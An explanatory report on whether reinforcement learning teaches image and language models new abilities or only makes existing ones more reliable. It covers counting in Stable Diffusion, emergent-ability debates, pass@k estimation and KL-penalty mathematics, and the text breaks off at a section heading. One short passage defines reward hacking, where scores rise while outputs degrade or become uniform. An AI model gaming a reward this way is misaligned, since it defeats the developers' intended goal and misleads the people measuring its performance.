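# Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities a base model lacks, with counting in image generators as the test case

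## Base models, reinforcement learning and the counting test

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, released by Stability AI in October 2024, is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. It has 2.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), few enough to run on an ordinary home computer. When asked for a photo of four giraffes, it may well draw three or five. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own pictures and an algorithm adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found that the share of single images that were correct on a set of counting prompts rose from 55% before this training to 94% after it.

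Before training, the model already drew the right number of objects about half the time. The training rewarded only pictures the model had made itself and never showed it correct ones from another source. So perhaps the model could already draw four giraffes, and the training only made it do so more reliably rather than teaching it to count.

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning to improve answers in fields such as mathematics, and researchers disagree about whether it can add an ability that a model lacks or only bring out abilities it already has. The same question applies to image generators, and counting objects in pictures is a small and unusually clean way to test it.

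### Pretraining and what follows it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. An image generator learns to recover pictures from noise, with each picture's caption as a hint. Pretraining includes no counting exercises. If an image generator learns to draw four of something on request, it does so because the data included pictures of four things with captions that mentioned the number, and because using the number helped it recover the pictures.

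Training captions teach image generators little about counting. A picture of four giraffes captioned "giraffes at the zoo", for example, teaches nothing about the word "four". Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, that human-written captions tend to name the main subject and omit the background and composition. They therefore had another AI model write new captions for the training images and used a half-and-half mix of old and new.

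A base model, which has only been pretrained, can be hard to use even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly answers George W. Bush, but then continues with unwanted text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

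A base model is the model before the training step under study, here reinforcement learning, so it may already have had training beyond pretraining. Esser and colleagues, for example, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on small images, then on larger ones, and finally with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of outputs in which one is preferred to the other. Stability AI calls the newer family "base models" in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* but does not state whether the Medium version also had preference training. Comparing this base model with its reinforcement-trained successor therefore isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, not the effect of all training since pretraining.

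Post-training is any training after pretraining. One form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired output. To teach counting this way, a developer would collect pictures with known numbers of objects, caption them accurately, and train the model on them. Supervised fine-tuning might add new abilities because the examples can contain things the model would never have produced by itself.

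Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs instead of giving it examples. An algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. For an image generator, in Liu and colleagues' formulation, the situation is the prompt together with a partly cleaned-up noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The model receives a score only when the image is complete.

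That score is the reward. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check can compute, with no person's taste involved. Liu and colleagues reward counting by running an object detector over the finished picture and computing

reward = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested.

When a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image scores 1 if the detector counts four and 0.75 if it counts three or five. The score depends only on that count, not on how good the image looks.

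That indifference creates a problem, which researchers call reward hacking: the reward goes up while the pictures get worse, or all come out alike. The usual guard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model),

where the KL term is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than it was under the base model. The constant β sets the price of moving away.

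Raising the success rate on a prompt from 50% to 95% requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least about 0.5, using natural logarithms. Starting from 1%, the minimum is about 4.2, and from one in ten thousand it is about 8.6. This minimum grows slowly as success gets rarer, so a KL penalty does not by itself rule out making a very rare output common. The penalty does favour keeping the base model's correct pictures in their original proportions and producing them more often, because that reaches a given success rate with the least divergence.

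### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium first turns the prompt into numbers using text encoders, separate networks that were trained earlier and stay fixed while the image model trains. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), the model uses two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and one of T5, which learned from text alone. CLIP is good at subjects and styles but, according to *Generative Models* (2026), weak on complicated spatial arrangements. T5 complements this with a more detailed, word-by-word account of the prompt. The word "four" reaches the image network only as part of these numbers.

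The model works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network later expands into pixels. In the design Esser and colleagues chose, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 16 numbers in each, or 65,536 numbers altogether. These numbers are all random at first, and together they are the starting noise. A seed, which is a whole number that sets the random number generator, completely determines this noise.

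Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching model, which means that it travels from noise to picture along a learned velocity. In training, the developers blend a real picture with noise in some proportion,

blend = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise,

and the network sees the blend, the value of t and the caption. It has to estimate the difference between the noise and the picture, which is the velocity. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works down to t = 0 in small steps:

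next image = current image + (next t − current t) × velocity.

Because t is falling, the bracket is negative, so each step moves away from the noise and toward a picture. These are called denoising steps, and Liu and colleagues give the model's default as 40 steps.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the network's velocity at any moment as pointing toward the average of all the clean images consistent with the current noisy image and the prompt. At the start, nearly every picture of giraffes is consistent with the noise, so the average is a blur. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures fit, and the average sharpens into one scene with a particular number of giraffes.

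Most generators also use guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. In the common version, the network estimates the velocity twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided velocity = velocity without prompt + w × (velocity with prompt − velocity without prompt).

A guidance weight of w = 1 changes nothing, and Zhang and Liu sampled with w = 4.5. Guidance can only magnify existing differences, so if the network would produce the same velocity for "four giraffes" as for "five giraffes", no setting of w will separate them.

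With the ordinary sampler there is no further randomness after the starting noise. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture every time, and a new seed gives a new picture. Stability AI describes the large variation between seeds as intentional, a way of preserving a broad range of knowledge and styles. It also gives "success rate" a concrete meaning. When a model is right 55% of the time on a prompt, 55% of starting noises lead to a picture with the right number of objects, and the other 45% lead somewhere else. Reinforcement learning changes where the noises lead. (During training, Liu and colleagues add fresh randomness at every step as well, because the method needs varied attempts to compare.)

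### Why counting is a useful test

Whether a picture contains four giraffes is a question of fact. A person or an object detector can check it, though not perfectly, because animals overlap and detectors miss objects. Many other things people want from a picture are matters of degree, such as whether a sunset is dramatic enough, and reasonable people can disagree about them.

An experimenter can also make a counting task harder by changing "two" to "six" to "twenty" while keeping the object and the rest of the wording fixed. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, call counting one of the most persistent failures of text-to-image models and note that it worsens as the number grows. Counting requests therefore range from those a base model usually satisfies to those it almost never does. Because a number word can go with any noun, an experimenter can train a model on some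 objects or numbers and test it on others.

"Counting" is shorthand here for producing the number of objects specified in the prompt, which is all the test measures. An image generator does not tally objects as a child would.

A generator can also draw the right number of objects by luck. One that ignores number words and draws two, three, four or five giraffes equally often would be right 25% of the time on every request from two to five. A success rate above zero is therefore weak evidence of a skill. Better evidence is that the number of objects changes when the requested number does.

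### Three possible answers

The base model may already have had the skill but used it rarely or unreliably. If so, some starting noises already led to four giraffes because the prompt asked for four, and training made more of them do so. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain sharpening. If this explanation is right, the training was partly a convenience, since a user with a good way of checking the count could have spent more computing time generating several pictures with the base model and kept a correct one. Testing a model with one attempt per prompt therefore understates what it can do. Evaluators should generate many samples per prompt and measure how often at least one succeeds, a quantity known as pass@k.

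Another possibility is that the model had the component skills but did not combine them. It could draw a giraffe, place several separate objects in a scene, and respond to "four" when the objects were apples, yet it rarely or never combined these skills to draw four giraffes. Training can then add an ability, but it needs related prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds, so that a correction learned on apples can carry over to giraffes. The choice of training prompts matters much more here than in the previous case. Evaluation is also harder, because sampling the full task many times might produce no successes, and an evaluator could conclude that the ability was out of reach when a modest amount of training would produce it. Testing the component skills separately would give some warning of this.

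The generator that ignores number words does not fit neatly into either of these two accounts. It can produce pictures of two to five objects, but it does not link the words to the numbers. Repeated sampling would still turn up a correct picture for every request in that range, so it would look like a model with an unreliable skill. Reinforcement learning can use these chance successes, because the reward depends on whether the picture is right, not on why. But to do well on both "two" and "five", the trained model would have to start treating the words differently, which the base model never did.

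The remaining possibility is that the base model had no usable counting ability. Suppose one picture in a thousand meets the request, and training draws 24 pictures per prompt, as Liu and colleagues did. About 98 times in 100, none of the 24 will be correct. Partial credit can help, for example by scoring a picture with eighteen objects above one with ten when the request is for twenty, but only if improving the partial score leads to the full skill. If it does not, a developer has to supply what is missing through correctly captioned examples, a ready-made layout for the objects, or a better base model. An evaluator could then largely accept the base model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for this kind of training.

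The boundaries between these answers are not sharp. No finite number of failures shows that a success rate is zero, so the choice between "rare" and "absent" always depends on how many samples were drawn. A picture that appears once in a billion seeds is absent for practical purposes. The answer can also vary between counting prompts for the same model. A generator might have the skill to draw four giraffes but nothing usable for drawing twenty-five.

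## What counts as an emergent ability

The problem of telling "rare" from "absent" also arises in a debate about the size of language models. Large models could do things that smaller models of the same kind apparently could not, and researchers disagreed about whether the smaller ones really lacked the ability. The debate starts from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

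Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scores on many tasks rise steadily with compute, but on an emergent task they stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of compute and then climb well above it, so extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the climb.

One example of an emergent ability is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the score jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing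 even at their largest, around 5 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM beat guessing at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Word in Context also gives reason for caution in explaining a model's failures. GPT-3's developers suggested that its failure on the task might be due to its architecture or training objective, and they proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model of the same general design as GPT-3, later succeeded.

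This definition compares models of different sizes. Reinforcement learning changes one model without changing its size, so a rise in counting success from 55% to 94% is not emergence in the 2022 sense, however sudden it looks. Wei and colleagues also note that better training data may lower the threshold at which an ability emerges.

### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the correct answer to a task is a five-digit number, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

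| Accuracy per digit | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

As accuracy per digit improves, the average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, while the exact-match score starts near zero and rises sharply only late. Digits are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but GPT-3's arithmetic still followed this pattern. When they rescored the same answers by how many corrections each needed, the jump became a smooth rise.

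Short tests also make an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. If a model has a 0.2 chance of getting each digit right, its chance of getting all five digits right is 0.00032, or about one in 3,000, so it will nearly always score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and found that every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance on both of their arithmetic tasks.

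Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model usually scores 1 if it gives the right option its highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can flip the result. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scores, exact match and this multiple-choice grade. They also created jumps deliberately. In small networks that reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff made an "ability" appear abruptly.

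Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models already gave higher probability to the correct answers while their accuracy stayed close to random. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it does not predict the model size at which accuracy will start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages, but they do not deny that large models can have such abilities.

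People often care about the all-or-nothing score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a picture of five giraffes fails a request for four. So the jumps can still matter to users, but the objection does undermine the inference that a model scoring about zero has none of the skill.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply. It proposes replacing model size as the yardstick with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word-piece that came next. Size is a poor yardstick because a small model with good training can outperform a large one. LLaMA-13B, for example, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering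 57 subjects.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower pretraining loss have.

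They also checked whether the scoring had created the bend. On MMLU and C-Eval they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right option, and the bend was still there. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, was more complicated. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better, and it did improve before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% gets

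(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and until the loss reached the threshold, the models did no better than that. A model can get as far as 0.75 by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any right ones.

This answers the scoring objection well for multiple-choice exams, but less well for mathematics, where Du and colleagues scored only exact final answers. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text, since losses on different collections of text are not comparable. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a synthetic task of recalling and continuing number sequences. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but models of all sizes gained a given recall ability at about the same loss.

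### Sudden gains within one training run

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow individual models through training instead of comparing finished models of different sizes. Measuring ability with a threshold can create false jumps, but real jumps can also disappear in an average. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split a smooth overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found frequent sudden improvements that the overall loss had hidden.

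The same task can also show either smooth improvement with model size or an abrupt jump, depending on which random seeds a researcher plots. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different seeds and tested on numbers of unfamiliar length. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia language models of several sizes, with ten random initializations per size and many saved checkpoints. In one task, the model sees a run of numbers repeat and must supply the next one. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The probability of the right answer, a continuous measure,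 stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint before the leap and replaced some of its attention patterns with those from the first checkpoint after the leap. Attention patterns determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each point. Replacing the patterns in 16 or fewer attention heads, the components that compute them, recovered most of the missing performance. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed for the task but was drawing on the wrong parts of the text.

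Another objection concerns the source of the abilities rather than how they are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). On this view, a large model may be better at using the examples without having gained a separate new ability for each task.

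In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in losses on individual examples and inside models. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under changes of score, data subset and prompt, and if someone can point to a mechanism. Few of the tasks on the original 2022 list have had all four checks.

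### Using fine-tuning to predict emergence

If small models have part of a skill before it shows, a little training might bring it out early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to forecast emergence. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA language models on particular tasks and compared them with the same checkpoints given only a few examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models' performance also stayed near chance before rising, but the rise began in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it begin in even weaker ones.

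They described each curve as flat and then straight:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. They then fitted the way E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

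Snell and colleagues fitted this using only models with 3 billion parameters, which had trivial scores on all four test tasks, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. Every forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. When they used only still weaker checkpoints, they could predict emergence about four times ahead in training compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on the other two tasks. That range is useful, but too short to help a developer planning a model with a hundred times the compute.

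They also tested Meta's LLaMA 2 on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. With ordinary prompting, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion one solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold toward weaker models, and the fitted curve predicted that the ability would emerge under ordinary prompting at around 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check that prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

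Snell and colleagues do not settle why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that more pretraining would eventually have produced, or it might bring out a skill the model already has. Their forecasts would be the same either way.

### Image generators that combine concepts late

Image generators are simpler to study, because an experimenter can build the whole training set and know exactly what it leaves out. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models to draw circles or triangles in red or blue and in two sizes. Diffusion models, like flow-matching models, turn noise into pictures. The training set covered four of the eight combinations of shape, color and size. Three of the other four differed from some training example in only one property, and the last, a small blue triangle, differed from every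 training example in at least two.

The models learned the combinations in that order. They learned rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data, the combinations one step away at around the 20th, and the small blue triangle, quite suddenly, at around the 40th.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, for the right shape, the right colour and the right size. This is the five-digit calculation again: three properties at 0.8 each give a product of only 0.51. A score that added up the three properties rose smoothly. But scoring was only part of the story, because the model really did learn to change the triangle's colour late, and until then it could not draw the picture. They offer a simple model of why combinations lag. If each of n separate skills has probability p of being learned at each step, then the chance of having all of them after t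 steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, a single skill has a 41% chance of being in place after 5 steps, and three skills have a 7% chance of all being in place. After 20 steps, those chances are 88% and 68%.

A sequel suggests that the skill forms even earlier than this account implies. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of their five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the same models. In one, they added the component for "blue" to the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a picture. In the other, they asked for a more extreme blue than any in the training set. Both methods worked in all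 five runs from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked much before that.

For about 2,000 steps, and in some runs indefinitely, the models could draw small blue circles but did not do so when asked normally. Park and colleagues describe this gap with a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it. They found the same gap with photographs of celebrities. A model that had to combine "female" with "with hat" still failed on ordinary prompts after two million training steps, but changing its activations produced women with hats.

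Incomplete captions widened the gap. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles, the models took longer to learn to draw blue triangles. When they removed it from all of those captions, the models drew a red triangle when asked for a blue one. Captions that leave out the number of giraffes could plausibly harm counting in a similar way. However, these networks were tiny and had two or three properties to combine, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying such results directly to large generators.

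### Four senses of "absent"

"The model cannot do this" can mean at least four things, and experiments often support one of them while people hear another.

In the weakest sense, a model lacks an ability if it fails on the first try. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets 45% of single images wrong on Zhang and Liu's counting prompts, but that doesn't show that it can never draw four giraffes.

A stronger claim is that the model is never right, even in many tries, which researchers test with pass@k. But pass@k also counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on four-option exam questions has about a 94% chance of getting a given question right at least once in ten tries. It would pass this test, although it rightly counts as lacking the ability under Du and colleagues' loss threshold.

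Absence can also mean that researchers find no trace of the skill in the model's internal activations. By this test, a model can appear more capable than its outputs suggest. Barez and colleagues describe networks learning modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on remainders, as on a clock face. For a long stretch of training, such a network answers new problems at about chance level while the internal mechanism for solving them is already developing. Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used the activations to produce the right picture. Detecting information inside a network is weaker evidence, because the network may not use it. Failure to find anything may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place.

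In the last sense, a model lacks a skill if light fine-tuning does not bring it out. LLaMA 2 scored near zero on APPS problems, so it lacked the ability to solve them in the first sense, but fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting alone would. Okawa and colleagues found the opposite. In one of their training sets, a particular code in the prompt appeared only with small triangles, and the model drew small triangles whenever it saw that code, even when the full prompt called for a small circle. Fine-tuning did not fix this. Adding the failing combinations to the training data made the model forget others it had known. The original training set had contained small circles under a different code, so the model was missing a link between the prompt and the picture, and that link was harder to add than one might expect.

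The amount of fine-tuning matters a great deal, since enough examples could teach a model something entirely new. The smallest sets that Snell and colleagues found useful often had a few hundred examples. At that size, fine-tuning seems more likely to be building on something the model already has, though this isn't proven.

The second sense matters most for reinforcement learning, because training cannot reward a skill that appears only when someone edits the activations. In Park and colleagues' celebrity model, for example, a reward for hats will not help if ordinary prompts never produce a woman with a hat, even though the model can draw one. A developer could instead generate the pictures by changing the activations and then fine-tune the model on those pictures.

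## Sampling the base model many times to see what it can already do

A direct way to find out whether a model ever solves a problem is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a language model, the samples are separate answers to one question. For an image generator, they are pictures made from different seeds. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

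pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.01, but its pass@256 is 0.92. The average pass@k over a set of problems is the expected share that the model solves at least once in k tries at each.

Researchers compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained version by plotting both averages against k. If training only made correct answers more frequent, the base model should catch up as k grows, because it can reach the same answers with more attempts. If training made new problems solvable, the trained model should keep a lead at large k.

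### Estimating pass@k, and what repeated failure proves

Nobody knows p in advance. An evaluator could draw exactly k samples and see whether any is correct, but that gives a noisy yes or no for each problem. The usual method is to draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, m, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

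Suppose an image generator makes 32 pictures, 2 of them correct, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@8. A random group of 8 misses both correct pictures only if both are among the other 24, which has probability (24/32) × (23/31), or about 0.56. The estimate of pass@8 is therefore about 0.44. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times. Putting the observed rate of 2/32 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 0.40, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

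When no sample is correct, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true success rate may not be. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n.

| Samples drawn, none correct | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.089 |
| 128 | 0.023 |
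| 256 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 0.003 |

A zero-coverage prompt is one that the base model never solved in the samples drawn. Experiments that count how many of these prompts a trained model solves need a second batch of samples from the base model as a control. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 prompts on any one try. After 128 samples per prompt, about 28 prompts will have no success. A second batch of 128 samples per prompt from the same untrained model would solve about 20 of those 28. Without the second batch, an experimenter could wrongly credit the training with about 20 new solutions.

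### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that started the current debate, covering mathematics, programming and questions about images.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. GRPO draws several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Yue and colleagues added two trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, that do well on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from a demanding American high-school competition. They tested on six benchmarks, drawing 128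 samples per problem on easier ones such as MATH500 and 1,024 on AIME and another competition set, AMC23.

With one sample per problem, the trained models were ahead. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. One of the two added models started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME and still lost the lead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

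The programming results looked similar. The starting models had already had some post-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning. On one set of problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers mathematical questions about images, on geometry problems also gave it an advantage over the original model that disappeared at large k.

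Yue and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves so they could follow it throughout training. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back 821 others for testing.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
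| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Training made single answers about four times as likely to be right, but the number of problems solved within 256 tries slowly fell. Five other algorithms gave similar results. On MATH500, however, models trained with each of the six algorithms solved slightly more problems within 256 tries than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%).

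The obvious remedies did not help much. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap either. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the model near its starting point.

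Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. They measured how surprising those solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability of each token)),

where a token is a word or piece of a word. The trained model's solutions looked as ordinary to the base model as its own more typical ones. I.e. nothing in the text gave them away as foreign. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. If a solution of 1,000 tokens contains one that the base model would choose once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. Repeated sampling is better evidence, because the base model has to produce the whole solution.

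Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model (here DeepSeek-R1), gave a different result. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, while the version trained with reinforcement learning did not. So pass@k can show when training adds abilities, and a network of that size could gain more ability than reinforcement learning had given it.

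In later slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues report that the pattern also held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger model trained purely with reinforcement learning. They word their claim more carefully there, limiting it to current methods in the open-source community and writing that the gains "rarely expand" what the model can solve.

Other researchers have found clear cases of sharpening on individual problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each.

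### Why reweighting is the expected result

The mathematics of the KL penalty gives a reason to expect sharpening. For one prompt taken alone, the distribution that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty is

trained probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where β is again the price of moving away from the base model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution the target. A little algebra turns the training objective for any candidate model into

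β × log Z − β × KL(candidate, target).

The first term does not depend on the candidate. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best candidate is the target itself.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every right answer gets multiplied by exp(1/β) and every wrong one by 1. The success rate therefore moves from p to q according to

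q / (1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. A success rate of 0.01 has odds of about 0.0101, which the multiplier raises to 1.50, so the new rate is 0.60. A rate of 0.5 becomes 0.993, a rate of 0.0001 becomes about 0.015, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its success rate under unrestricted sampling is never exactly zero. But Yue and colleagues, like many evaluators, set top-p to 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, roughly the last 5% of probability. This can make a rare solution impossible to sample during the test. In training, rewards can only act on answers the model produces. When every answer in a GRPO group fails, each one's reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them.

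The formula explains why the base model catches up with the trained model, but not why it overtakes it. Any success rate strictly between zero and one goes up at the optimum, so the trained model should not fall behind at any k. Something else must be lowering the success rate on some problems.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that training can set the outputs for each prompt separately. A real model uses one network for all prompts, so a change that improves the answer to one also alters the answers to others. The change can make the model fail on a prompt the base model sometimes got right. It can also raise the success rate on a prompt where the base model always failed, if training on related prompts taught something useful. "Zero stays zero" is therefore a theorem about a prompt in isolation, and it does not prove that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

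Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, reports two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. The formula would give both the same new rate, but after reinforcement learning the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems became solvable or unsolvable during a training run. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, including some from a benchmark held out of training. More problems became unsolvable, so the average pass@256 did not show the gains. Training can therefore make some problems newly solvable even when the curve is flat or falling, and a study that reports only averages can miss this.

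### Right answers from wrong reasoning

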